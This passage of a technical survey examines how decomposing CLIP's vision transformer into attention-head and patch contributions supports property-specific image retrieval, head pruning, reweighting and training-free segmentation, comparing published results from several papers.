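⟨m + d(A), m + d(B)⟩ = ⟨m + d(A), m⟩ + ⟨m, d(B)⟩ + ⟨d(A), d(B)⟩

For a given query A, the first part is the same for every image in the collection. The middle part depends only on B, so it gives the same images higher scores in every search. Only the last part compares the two images. Subtracting the head's average from both contributions would leave just this part, but the published formula doesn't subtract it.

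### Evidence from example images

Gandelsman and colleagues show the four nearest neighbours of a few query images under several heads of ViT-L. For one query, a colour head returns images with black-and-white objects and a counting head returns images with two objects. The examples look convincing, but without a retrieval score, readers can't tell how often the method works or how much better it is than using the whole embedding.

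A head's label can also be misleading. The descriptions for the counting head, L23.H10, mention numbers as well as groups. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, found that this head responds strongly to the handwritten digits in MNIST and the house numbers in SVHN. A search for pictures of two dogs might therefore also return pictures of the digit 2.

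Balasubramanian and colleagues search with several components at once. They use the same property score as for Waterbirds, but choose components whose score for the desired property most exceeds their score for any other. They add up these components' contributions and compare images by the cosine similarity of the sums. For a handbag with a leopard print, the pattern components return leopards. The fabric components return other glossy bags. This result is less informative because a search for similar objects would also return bags.

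These searches take place in the spaces of models such as DINO and DeiT, not in CLIP's. The linear maps into CLIP's space are used only to choose the components, so they can't have created the specialisation in the results.

The researchers tuned the number of components separately for each query image, using about nine for Swin and MaxViT and about three for the other models. The results didn't resemble the query at all when they used too few components, and resembled it in every respect when they used too many. An automatic search would have to choose the number without seeing the results, so it would probably do worse than these examples.

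To evaluate the property score, they ranked the components by how closely each one's similarity to texts such as "blue color" follows CLIP's similarity to the same texts across images. The rank correlation with the property score's ranking was between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the model. But the property score also measures how closely a component follows the whole embedding along these texts, so the two rankings should agree. Neither ranking uses labels for which images are actually blue.

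### CLIP-InterpreT

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIP-InterpreT, a tool for trying such searches. A user uploads an image and selects one of six CLIP models. The tool can find the image's nearest neighbours using a single head, or using all the heads with the same label combined. It can also use one head to search for images that match a text. Two other functions highlight the parts of an image that match a text.

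For a photo of pandas, searching with head L11.H7 of OpenAI's ViT-B-16 returns images with similar colours, while searching with L10.H5 returns images of other animals. The paper gives examples but no retrieval scores.

It does measure how suitable the models' heads are for this use. The association score is the share of late heads for which a person judged that at least three of the five TextSpan descriptions match the head's label. The entanglement score measures how often heads share a label, so a lower score means each property belongs to fewer heads.

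| Model | Training data | Association | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 0.145 | 0.520 |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 0.166 | 0.541 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 0.453 | 0.359 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 0.562 | 0.343 |

The ViT-L trained on LAION-2B does best on both measures, so it is the best candidate for searching by label, though the labels of 28 of its 64 late heads match fewer than three descriptions. The paper's main example of a colour search, in which an image of a tiger retrieves others with orange, black and green, uses the ViT-B-32 trained on DataComp. Only seven of that model's 48 late heads pass the test. Either its colour heads are among the seven or a search can work with heads whose descriptions are mixed, and a scored test could show which.

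### Scored tests of related methods

There seems to be no published test that scores searches with heads chosen by their labels. *Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval* (Nozawa, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it chooses heads by where they attend. The user draws a box around an object in the query image. For each head in the last layer, the method adds up the class token's attention to the patches in the box. It keeps the five heads with the highest totals, sets the output of the others to zero, and scales up the output of the remaining five to compensate.

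The researchers measured what share of the top 100 results contained the chosen kind of object. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects, the share rose from 52.6% to 55.7% with CLIP's ViT-B-16 and from 54.7% to 58.0% with ViT-L-14. Cropping the query to the box instead gave only 45.2% and 52.3%, presumably because the surroundings help CLIP recognise the object.

So choosing heads can improve a search, at least modestly. But a head that attends to a red car might contribute the car's colour, shape or type, and this method doesn't distinguish between them. In the main experiments, it also edits only the query, while the database images keep the contributions of all heads.

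*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) scores individual heads by how often they rank a target image first. It studies larger vision-language models rather than CLIP, and again uses the amount of attention a head gives each image as one of its criteria.

Another way to search by one property is to project the whole embedding onto directions that describe that property. *CLAY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write example descriptions of the property, such as a list of colours, and encodes them as text vectors. It finds the main directions in which these vectors differ, projects all image embeddings onto those directions, and compares the results by cosine similarity. Before projecting, it rotates the image embeddings because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the space.

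Like a search with one head, this needs no training and runs the model only once per image. The projection keeps anything that lies along the colour directions, whichever head it came from, while a search with a colour head keeps everything that head contributes, whether or not it concerns colour. CLAY would therefore be a good baseline for a test of searching by head.

### Searching for one attribute with the whole embedding

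*Highlighting What Matters* (Li, Gao and Du, 2025) introduces COCO-Facet, a benchmark that could be used for such a test. Its 9,112 text queries, such as "Find me an everyday image that shows the scene of the beach", cover eight kinds of attribute. For each query, the model must find the one correct image among 100. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the model ranks that image first, and Recall@5 is the share for which the image is in the top five.

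OpenAI's ViT-L-14 has a Recall@1 of 81.0% with ordinary COCO captions as queries, but only 33.7% on COCO-Facet. The table shows Recall@1 by attribute, in per cent. Random guessing would score 1%. VLM2Vec is about ten times as large as this CLIP model and is based on a language model that accepts images.

| Attribute | CLIP ViT-L-14 | VLM2Vec | VLM2Vec with prompt | VLM2Vec with linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
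| Animals | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.7 | 72.1 |
| Scenes | 55.2 | 69.8 | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| Objects | 53.1 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 57.1 |
| Number of people | 3.5 | 14.4 | 72.7 | 47.5 |
| Materials | 3.5 | 6.3 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| Time of day | 4.5 | 5.5 | 18.4 | 35.7 |
| Weather | 4.2 | 4.3 | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| Gestures | 6.8 | 9.8 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| All queries | 33.7 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 42.5 |

CLIP finds animals very well but does little better than chance on the last five attributes. Li and colleagues suggest that captions rarely mention things like the time of day, so training did little to make CLIP represent them prominently. They also found that CLIP tends to rank an image whose main subject resembles the query above one with the right object in the background.

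Their solution is promptable embeddings, which depend on a question as well as the image. GPT-4o writes one question per attribute, such as "What gesture are the people making in this image?", and VLM2Vec processes each image with the question. Recall@1 for the number of people rises from 14.4% to 72.7%. For the time of day, Recall@5 rises from 12.9% to 82.4%, a much larger gain than in Recall@1.

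However, each new question requires running the large model again on every image. If users' questions are predictable, the system can process the images in advance and have GPT-4o pick the best question for each query, which gives a Recall@1 of 52.8%. For unexpected questions, the system runs the model with the question on only 100 images and uses the results to estimate a linear map from the ordinary embeddings to the promptable ones. It then applies the map to the text query, so the other images need no further processing.

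The linear map uses only VLM2Vec's ordinary embeddings for most of the collection, yet it raises Recall@1 for the number of people to 47.5%. The ordinary embeddings must therefore already contain much of the missing information, even though other differences between images usually outweigh the number of people.

The same could be true of CLIP, in which case a counting head might do much better than the whole embedding. But none of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested selects heads. Testing this would take little compute, because a single run of CLIP yields every head's contribution.

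### Searching for heads that harm retrieval

Silencing some heads might also improve ordinary searches, in which a caption describes the whole image. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin et al.) looked for such heads using the softened form of silencing that shifts attention from the patches to the class token. In a Chinese-language ViT-B, silencing L11.H6 alone raised mean recall (the average of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10) from 79.9% to 81.1%. Silencing every head that was harmful on its own raised it to 82.5%.

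Heads affect each other, so combining all the individually harmful heads doesn't necessarily give the best set. The 144 heads form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets, which is too many to try. Two methods search for a good set, each using 1,000 image-caption pairs.

One is a genetic algorithm. It represents each set as a list of ones and zeros, keeps the better lists, and combines and randomly changes them for up to 100 generations. Its measure of quality is

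fitness = average over captions of (similarity to the right image − similarity to the most similar wrong image)

The other method uses backpropagation. It multiplies each head's attention to the patches by a factor between 0 and 1, and trains these factors with CLIP's usual objective while the rest of the model stays fixed. This takes two to eight minutes on eight GPUs, compared with half an hour to three hours for the genetic algorithm.

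The table shows mean recall, in per cent, for finding images from captions. The models are from OpenCLIP, and all 1,000 image-caption pairs came from COCO's training set.

| Model | COCO, intact | Genetic | Backpropagation | Flickr30k, intact | Genetic | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 58.9 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| ViT-L | 63.7 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
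| ViT-H | 66.8 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 89.7 |

Recall improves in every case. On COCO, the edit closes most of the gap between ViT-L and the larger ViT-H. The gains on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, show that the chosen heads aren't specific to COCO. In a test with the Chinese models, fine-tuning the whole model on 1,000 pairs matched or beat the head search on the collection that supplied the pairs but did worse on a different one.

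The researchers repeated the search with 500 ImageNet examples added, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points. The gain is small: ViT-L's 74.1% after the edit is still about a point below what Gandelsman and colleagues measured for the intact model, probably because the two studies used different prompts. Better prompts may therefore raise accuracy as much as removing the heads does.

### Failures on unfamiliar images

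The gains don't extend to images that look very different from COCO photographs. On ReCoS, a benchmark of 12 types of search, ViT-B's average Recall@1 rose from 74.8% to about 77.5% on the nine types that use natural images. On the other three, whose images show code, calculations and Chinese text on plain backgrounds, it fell from 17.1% to 14.6% with the genetic algorithm and 14.3% with backpropagation.

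Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to both the unfamiliar images and the difficulty of the tasks, which require reasoning that CLIP never learned. With the genetic algorithm, nearly all of the decline comes from the images of code, where Recall@1 dropped from 27.7% to 20.3%. Difficulty alone can't explain this drop, because CLIP could evidently match some of these images before the edit. Nothing in the search favored keeping heads that COCO photographs don't need.

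The edit made almost no difference on synthetic pictures of coloured blocks from the Cola benchmark. CLIP scored under 8% with or without it, so the difficulty of the task is a plausible explanation for this result.

### Reweighting directions within heads

Basile and colleagues adjust parts of each head's contribution separately, rather than removing whole heads. They first tested selecting whole heads on ten classification datasets. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L, they ranked the heads by how well each one classified labelled images on its own, kept the best 5% (about 19 of 384) and set everything else to zero. Average accuracy was 73%, compared with 70% for the intact model and 33% for random heads.

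The improvement comes entirely from MNIST, where accuracy rose from 54% to 85%. On the other nine datasets, the average is 71.4% with or without the edit. Matching the whole model with 19 heads is still remarkable, but each dataset may require a different 19.

Their main method, ResiDual, starts by finding the principal components of each head's contributions on ImageNet, which are the directions in which the contributions vary most. It then multiplies the part along each direction by its own weight:

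new contribution = Σ over directions j of λ(j) · ⟨contribution − average, direction j⟩ · direction j

A weight of 0 removes a direction, a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a larger weight strengthens it. ResiDual learns the weights from labelled images and keeps the text vectors of the classes fixed. Its full version treats the MLPs' contributions in the same way.

The table compares edits of ViT-L by accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten datasets and separately for the house numbers in SVHN.

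| Edit | Trained weights | Average | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 41 |
| One weight per head | 384 | 84 | 70 |
| One weight per direction of the whole embedding | 768 | 84 | 64 |
| ResiDual, heads only | 13,200 | 91 | 85 |
| ResiDual, heads and MLPs | 43,000 | 92 | 86 |
| Linear map of the whole embedding | 590,000 | 91 | 75 |

Weighting the directions of the whole embedding works as well on average as weighting the heads, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on splitting the embedding into heads. An ordinary linear map also reaches the same average as ResiDual on heads, but uses about 45 times as many weights.

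The exception is SVHN, where ResiDual beats the linear map by about ten points. Basile and colleagues found a similar gap in the two other models they tested, and suggest that the final embedding lacks the features needed to read house numbers. This can happen when two heads contribute along the same direction, one with useful information and the other with noise. No edit can separate the two contributions after the model has added them, but ResiDual can weight them differently beforehand.

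ResiDual needs labelled examples for every new task, and the researchers tested it only on classification. Its weights could in principle also emphasise one property in an image search, but learning them would require examples of images that match in that property.

### Choosing heads by results instead of labels

Neither of these methods uses TextSpan's labels to choose what to change. Lin and colleagues silence 31% to 40% of all heads, or about 130 in ViT-L. TextSpan's labels cover only the 64 heads in the last four layers, so at least half of the silenced heads have no label.

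Removing heads by label, as on Waterbirds, also tests whether the labels are right. A search for better recall keeps any set of heads that improves it, so its success shows that the intact model wasn't ideal for the task, but not why.

A clear label also doesn't make a head a good candidate for removal. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu and colleagues found that silencing the heads with the most consistent descriptions usually lowered accuracy more than silencing the same number of other heads at random. In the ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on Food-101, a test of recognizing dishes, fell from 91.0% to 86.5%. But silencing the same heads raised accuracy on pictures of pet breeds from 54.1% to 56.1%.

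## Segmenting an image from patch contributions

A search with one head sums that head's output over all patches, which loses the information about where things are in the image. Summing over heads and layers instead gives one vector per patch, and comparing these vectors with a text shows which parts of the image raise the image's score for that text. Gandelsman and colleagues used these vectors for segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object. Their method needs the object's name but no training.

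### From contributions to a mask

To segment a dog, the method takes five steps:

1. Encode "An image of a dog" with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Run the image through CLIP and add up each patch's contributions over heads and layers.
3. Take the inner product of each patch contribution with the text vector. Laid out in the patches' positions, these scores form a heatmap.
4. Make a heatmap for every ImageNet class in the same way, and subtract the average of these heatmaps from the one for "dog".
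5. Mark the patches above a threshold as dog and the rest as background.

Step 4 is there because some patches score highly with any class description. The descriptions share most of their words, so their text vectors share a large component. A patch whose contribution lies along that component gets a high score for "dog", "teapot" and every other class. The table shows this effect with invented numbers.

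| Patch | Score for "dog" | Average score over all classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dog's back | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bright window | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Floor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Before the subtraction, the window scores higher than the dog's back, so no threshold can separate the dog from its surroundings. Afterwards, any threshold between 0 and 0.2 separates them.

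Because the inner product is linear, subtracting the average heatmap is the same as subtracting the average text vector:

⟨c(i), t_dog⟩ − average over classes k of ⟨c(i), t_k⟩ = ⟨c(i), t_dog − average text vector⟩

The final heatmap therefore measures how much more a patch supports "dog" than it supports an average class. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report results without the subtraction, so it isn't clear how much the method's accuracy depends on that step.

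The heatmap leaves out the MLP terms and the heads' contributions from the class token, which has no position in the image. Leaving these out loses little, since replacing both with their averages lowers ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy by only 1.4 points.

### The test on ImageNet-Segmentation

Gandelsman and colleagues used a test that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) had applied to heatmaps in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The test uses ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet pictures from 445 categories, with outlines of the main object. Each method receives the correct class and has to separate the object from the background.

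The test uses three measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly labeled as foreground or background. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and mIoU averages this over foreground and background. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the raw scores rank foreground pixels above background pixels, so it doesn't depend on the threshold.

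| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 |
| Partial LRP | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 |
| Rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| GradCAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Patch contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

The other six methods were designed to explain a model's output, not to segment images. Raw attention uses the class token's attention weights on the patches in one layer. Rollout adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix, to account for the part of a token that the layer leaves unchanged, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together. Neither method uses the text, so both give the same map for "dog" as for "sofa".

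GradCAM weights the features in a late layer by their gradients, which measure how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in each feature. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) divides the class score among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input, keeping the total constant. Partial LRP stops before it reaches the input. Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance of each attention matrix entry by its gradient, discard the negative products, and then combine the layers as in rollout.

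Patch contributions beat the best of these methods by 7.0 points in mIoU and 3.3 in mAP. They have an advantage over raw attention because they include what a head copies from a patch as well as how strongly it attends to that patch.

### What the test leaves out

ImageNet-Segmentation is an easy form of segmentation. The images mostly show one central object, and the method receives that object's name, so it doesn't have to identify the object or distinguish between several classes. A map that highlights whatever stands out can do well, which is why raw attention reaches 43.83 mIoU without any text.

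The test also seems to be a poor measure of accuracy at fine boundaries. The three models in the original paper have patches 14 or 16 pixels wide. In their later paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the test, apparently with a ViT-B-32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide and give only 49 scores for a standard image. Patch contributions scored higher there, with an mIoU of 58.1.

A good mask may not be a good explanation. Chefer and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether a heatmap should cover the whole object or only the few places that determine the answer. If CLIP recognises a toucan by its beak, an accurate explanation would highlight the beak and score poorly as a mask of the bird.

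Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, found that the two goals can conflict. They compared their gradient-based heatmaps with those of CLIPSurgery, which changes CLIP's attention, on a different set of 12,419 ImageNet pictures. CLIPSurgery produced better masks, with an IoU of 34.7% against 28.7% for Grad-ECLIP. But when they deleted pixels in the order each heatmap ranked them, CLIP's accuracy fell faster with Grad-ECLIP, averaging 24.6% over the deletions compared with 31.2% for CLIPSurgery.

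Zhao and colleagues didn't test patch contributions, but they did try a variant of their method that is close to using the last layer's contributions alone. It multiplies each patch's value vector by the class token's attention to that patch and by the gradient of the score. They rejected it because CLIP's attention falls on so few patches that the map looked like raw attention. This problem may affect Gandelsman's method less, because it uses many layers and keeps the heads separate, whereas Zhao and colleagues merged each layer's heads into one.

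### Comparing two texts and looking at one head

The same calculation can show why an image matches one text better than another. Subtracting the heatmap for text B from the heatmap for text A gives

contrast at patch i = ⟨c(i), t_A − t_B⟩

Patches with positive values push the image towards A, and those with negative values push it towards B. The background subtraction in step 4 is a special case where B is the average class. In the examples from Gandelsman and colleagues, the highlighted areas match what one text mentions and the other doesn't.

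Such a map can help diagnose errors. If CLIP classifies a duck in a forest as a landbird, the contrast between "waterbird" and "landbird" would show how much of the error comes from the patches that contain trees. In their work on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues generated pictures to fool CLIP by adding objects that its neurons associate with the wrong class. Their heatmaps show that the added objects contribute most to the mistake, and that the object CLIP should have recognised, such as a horse, contributes least.

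Heatmaps for a single head use the contributions before they are added up over heads:

score of patch i under head h of layer l = ⟨c(i, l, h), t⟩

Here t is one of the head's TextSpan descriptions. Patch contributions can help check these descriptions. If a head responds to triangles, the patches that contain triangles should contribute most to its "isosceles triangle" output, and in one example they do. In another, the location head L22.H13 responds most strongly to "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches responsible show the Eiffel Tower.

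This evidence is a selection of pictures, and nobody has scored how often the highlighted patches fit the description. The check also works only for properties that appear in a specific part of the image. A description such as "Image with six subjects" applies to the whole picture, so its heatmap would be hard to judge.

### Segmenting with neurons

Patch contributions tend to highlight the most distinctive parts of an object and miss the rest. Gandelsman and colleagues got fuller masks from the neurons in the MLPs. They had found that each neuron's contribution to the embedding through later attention heads lies roughly along one direction in CLIP's space. To segment a dog, they pick the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions have the largest absolute inner products with the text vector. They average these neurons' activations at each patch, rescale the result to between 0 and 1,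 and mark everything above 0.5 as dog.

On ImageNet-Segmentation, this reaches 78.1% pixel accuracy, 59.0 mIoU and 84.9 mAP, compared with 76.5%, 58.1 and 84.1 for patch contributions in the same model. The 0.9-point gain in mIoU is much smaller than the gap between patch contributions and the older methods.

The neuron method uses a decomposition only to choose the neurons. Its heatmap shows where those neurons are active, whether or not the class token attends to those patches. This could explain why the heatmap covers more of the object. For example, a dog's flank can activate a "dog" neuron even if the late heads take their information from the face.

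### Patch contributions as a baseline

Later work on heatmaps has used patch contributions for comparison, often calling them "TextSpan", although the segmentation doesn't use that algorithm. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) compares them with maps from Flux, a model that generates images from text. Its method adds a vector for each concept, such as "dog" or "sky". These vectors take in information from the image patches without affecting them. The method then compares the attention layers' outputs for the concepts with their outputs for the patches.

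They tested on ImageNet-Segmentation and on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. In the first two columns of results, each image has one class, and each method separates foreground from background. In the last column, each method labels every patch with one of several concepts. All figures are mIoU.

| Map | ImageNet-Segmentation | VOC, one class | VOC, several classes |
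|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contributions (CLIP) | 54.50 | 56.24 | 38.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 61.95 | 57.08 | – |
| DINO's attention | 69.44 | 64.33 | – |
| DAAM (Stable Diffusion XL) | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| Flux's own text-to-image attention | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| ConceptAttention (Flux) | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

ConceptAttention scores highest in every column, and beats patch contributions by 13.3 points when there are several classes. Part of its advantage comes from normalising each patch's scores across concepts, so that a higher score for one concept lowers the others. The researchers gave it background words such as "grass" and "sky" as well as the correct class, and the normalisation raised its mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation from 64.95 to 71.04.

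DINO's result shows that ImageNet-Segmentation depends little on language. DINO learned from images without labels or captions, and its attention map takes no text, but it beats patch contributions by almost 15 points. With several classes, DINO's map is useless because it doesn't distinguish between them. In that setting, patch contributions come second in mIoU, well ahead of DAAM, which uses the attention maps of an older image generator. In pixel accuracy they come third, at 73.8%, behind Flux's own attention at 79.5%.

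The table also appears to reverse the original comparison with the method of Chefer and colleagues, which scored 47.47 in the first test and 61.95 here. The figures for patch contributions on ImageNet-Segmentation match the original figures to two decimal places, so Helbling and colleagues probably copied them. They may have taken the figures for the older methods from another paper that tested a different model. Chefer's team worked on transformers trained as classifiers, which could well produce better heatmaps for ImageNet classes than CLIP does. The VOC results, where the two methods score within a point of each other, are better evidence that the original lead was partly specific to the first test.

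### Neuron-and-head pairs in ResNet models

In open-vocabulary segmentation, a harder task, a method labels every pixel with one of a list of classes given as text. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* uses contributions for this task in versions of CLIP built on ResNet. These models process the image with convolutions, then combine all positions into the embedding with a single attention layer. The output therefore splits into paths that each run from one neuron in the last convolutional block through one attention head.

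Each neuron-and-head pair contributes along roughly one direction in CLIP's space. For every class, the method ranks the pairs by how similar their directions are to the class name and keeps the top 20,000, about one in seven. It then computes

score of a class at position i = Σ over pairs (n, h) of [activation of neuron n at i] × ⟨contribution of head h from i, text vector⟩

A position scores highly only if the neuron is active there and the head draws class-related information from it. This can remove errors that appear in only one of the two maps. In one picture, the neuron maps for "dog" also highlight a cat, and multiplying them by the head maps reduces this error.

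The test used PASCAL Context, whose photographs have labels for surroundings as well as objects. All results below except the last are for the same ResNet model.

| Method | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Neuron maps only | 16.5 |
| Self-self attention | 22.2 |
| MaskCLIP | 22.8 |
| Head maps only | 24.7 |
| Neuron-and-head pairs | 26.2 |
| SC-CLIP, on a ViT-B-16 | 40.1 |

MaskCLIP and self-self attention both change how the last attention layer works. The pairs beat MaskCLIP by 3.4 points. More than half of this gain comes from the head maps, which are patch contributions kept separate by head, and multiplying them by the neuron maps adds 1.5 points.

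The choice of pairs seems less important than the method's description suggests. Keeping only the 100 best-matching pairs gives 20.0, much worse than keeping 20,000, most of which have little similarity to the class name. The researchers expected the opposite, because the maps become noisier with more pairs. They tried ten values for the number of pairs and report results for only one dataset, so 20,000 may not be the best choice elsewhere.

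The method does well given that ResNet is a poor starting point, but it scores almost 14 points below SC-CLIP, which uses self-self attention on a vision transformer. ResNet reduces each side of the image by a factor of 32, while that transformer reduces it by 16, so ResNet has a quarter as many positions for the same image. The class token in these ResNets also attends extremely strongly to the last position, whatever the image shows, which distorts any map that depends on attention. Correcting for this added 0.36 points with 100 pairs and almost nothing with more pairs.

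### Why good heatmaps make poor segmentations

In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested patch contributions in vision transformers on several classes. They used the contributions from one layer at a time instead of summing them over layers, and compared them with two other vectors for each patch: its token's final state, and its value vector in the last layer, before weighting by attention.

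Two of the tests use boxes drawn around objects in COCO photographs. Region accuracy measures how often the average of the vectors inside a box is most similar to the correct category. Pointing accuracy measures how often the patch with the highest score for a category lies inside the box. The last column is the average mIoU over five segmentation datasets. The model is a ViT-B-16, and all figures are percentages.

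| Vector for each patch | Region accuracy | Pointing accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | 11.3 | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Value vector, last layer | 8.4 | 21.8 | 26.3 |
| Contribution, third-last layer | 25.5 | 60.9 | 16.5 |
| Contribution, second-last layer | 37.0 | 62.7 | 20.4 |
| Contribution, last layer | 43.1 | 65.7 | 25.6 |

The final tokens do badly throughout, which isn't surprising because CLIP's training never uses them. The last layer's contributions are far better than the value vectors at finding and naming an object, but slightly worse at segmentation.

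The attention weights probably explain this. Suppose the class token gives a sheep patch a weight of 0.1 and a grass patch a weight of 0.001. In a heatmap for "sheep", these weights make the sheep patch stand out and suppress the grass, which is ideal for pointing. They also let the sheep patches dominate the average over a box. But segmentation compares the scores of different classes within the same patch. If every head gave the grass patch a weight of 0.001, its scores for "grass" and "sheep" would both shrink a thousandfold, and the same class would score highest as without any weights. In practice, the heads give a patch different weights, which changes the mixture of their contributions, but this evidently doesn't improve segmentation.

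This doesn't explain why value vectors are worse than final tokens at naming regions but more than twice as good at segmenting images. The two experiments may have processed the value vectors differently.

Neither vector takes account of neighbouring patches. When Liu and colleagues let each patch average the value vectors of similar patches, measuring similarity by comparing queries with queries, mIoU rose from 26.3 to 37.5. They then used the contributions to limit this averaging. The contributions give each patch a provisional label and a confidence, and the method assigns a cost to every step between adjacent patches:

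cost = 1 + (lower of the two confidences, if the labels differ)

Patches that are far apart by this measure share less information, so a sheep patch takes little information from the grass across a clear boundary. Limiting sharing in this way raised mIoU to 39.8.

The contributions therefore add at most 2.3 points to a method that gets most of its accuracy from averaging over similar patches. The actual gain may be smaller, because every step carries a penalty of at least 1, so the rule favours nearby patches even when all the labels agree. The researchers didn't test the rule without the labels, which would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of favouring nearby patches.

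## Segmenting by changing CLIP's last attention layer

Most of TraceCLIP's accuracy came from averaging over similar patches, an idea from an older line of work that doesn't use the class token at all. Methods of this kind take the final states of the patch tokens, which CLIP ignores, multiply them by the projection matrix P and compare the results with text vectors:

label of patch i = class with the highest cos(P · LN(z(i, L)), text vector of the class)

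Here L is the last layer and LN is the final layer normalisation. With a ViT-B-16, the method turns a 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of labels, then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. It usually cuts larger images into overlapping windows.

Unmodified CLIP segments images very badly. *SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023) reports an mIoU of 3.1% on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 classes, and 5.7% on COCO-Stuff, which has 171. Models trained on outlined images often reach about 40% on both. A few small edits to CLIP's last layer close much of the gap without training. *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* (Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2024) reports an average of 13.6% over eight benchmarks for CLIP and 39.4% for the edited version.

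### Why unmodified patch tokens make poor labels

CLIP's training does not optimize the final state of a patch token to match the right text. In the last layer, the patch tokens affect the image embedding only through their keys and values, which determine where the class token attends and what it copies. The layer also computes a query for each patch token, adds an attention output to the token and runs the result through the MLP, but none of this affects the embedding.

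Wang and colleagues noticed that CLIP often recognises what is in a picture but puts the labels in the wrong places. In one image, it labelled a flamingo as water and the water as flamingo. They traced the problem to the last layer's attention, where patches in quite different places attend to nearly the same parts of the image and so collect similar information.

Shao, Tian and colleagues (2024) report in *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* that, in CLIP's deeper layers, a few "global" patches attract attention from all the others and gather information about the whole image. The class token then attends mainly to these patches and very little to the rest. This may make it easier to match an image with a caption, but it obscures the connections between patches that show the same object.

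What the tokens already hold before the last layer also hurts segmentation. *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) splits each patch's state in that layer into the residual, which is what the token held before the layer, and the attention output, which is what the heads add. On COCO-Stuff with a ViT-B-16, segmenting with the sum of the two gave an mIoU of 4.4%, compared with 11.6% for the attention output alone and 0.01% for the residual alone.

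They found that a few entries of the residual are extremely large and that most patches share the same large entries, so cosine similarity hardly distinguishes the patches. For example, the vectors (90, 1, 0) and (90, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, even though they differ in every entry except the first. DINO, which was trained without captions, doesn't have this problem.

### MaskCLIP keeps only the value vectors

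Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, first tried to fine-tune CLIP for segmentation. The result worked on the classes in the training data but failed on others, probably because fine-tuning broke the match between image and text vectors. They then left the weights alone and changed only how the last layer mixes the patches. The layer's attention output for patch i is

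Σ over heads h and tokens j of A(i, j, h) · W_VO(L, h) · z(j, L−1)

A(i, j, h) = softmax over j of q(i) · k(j) / √d

where q(i) and k(j) are the query of token i and the key of token j in that head, and d is their number of entries. MaskCLIP sets A to 1 for the patch itself and to 0 for every other token. Each patch then keeps its own value vector and receives nothing from elsewhere.

MaskCLIP makes this edit because CLIP builds its image embedding by adding up value vectors from all over the image. If the sum matches a caption, the individual vectors probably already describe what is at each position. With a ViT-B-16, the edit raised mIoU from 9.0% to 21.7% on PASCAL Context (59 classes) and from 4.3% to 12.5% on COCO-Stuff. MaskCLIP can also segment unusual classes such as Batman and the Joker. But it has to choose from the list of classes it is given, and it labelled a teddy bear as bedclothes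 when the list had no class for teddy bears.

Since each patch gets its label independently, the maps are noisy, as *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) also points out. Zhou and colleagues added two refinements. One removes every class whose confidence stays below 0.5 across the whole image. The other, key smoothing, averages the class scores of patches with similar keys:

new score of patch i = Σ over j of cos(k(i), k(j)) · score of patch j

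Together they raise the results to 25.5% on Context and 14.6% on COCO-Stuff. Key smoothing can be too strong, and in one picture it labelled every pixel as horse. But it already uses the main idea of later methods, which is to let patches share information when their keys are similar.

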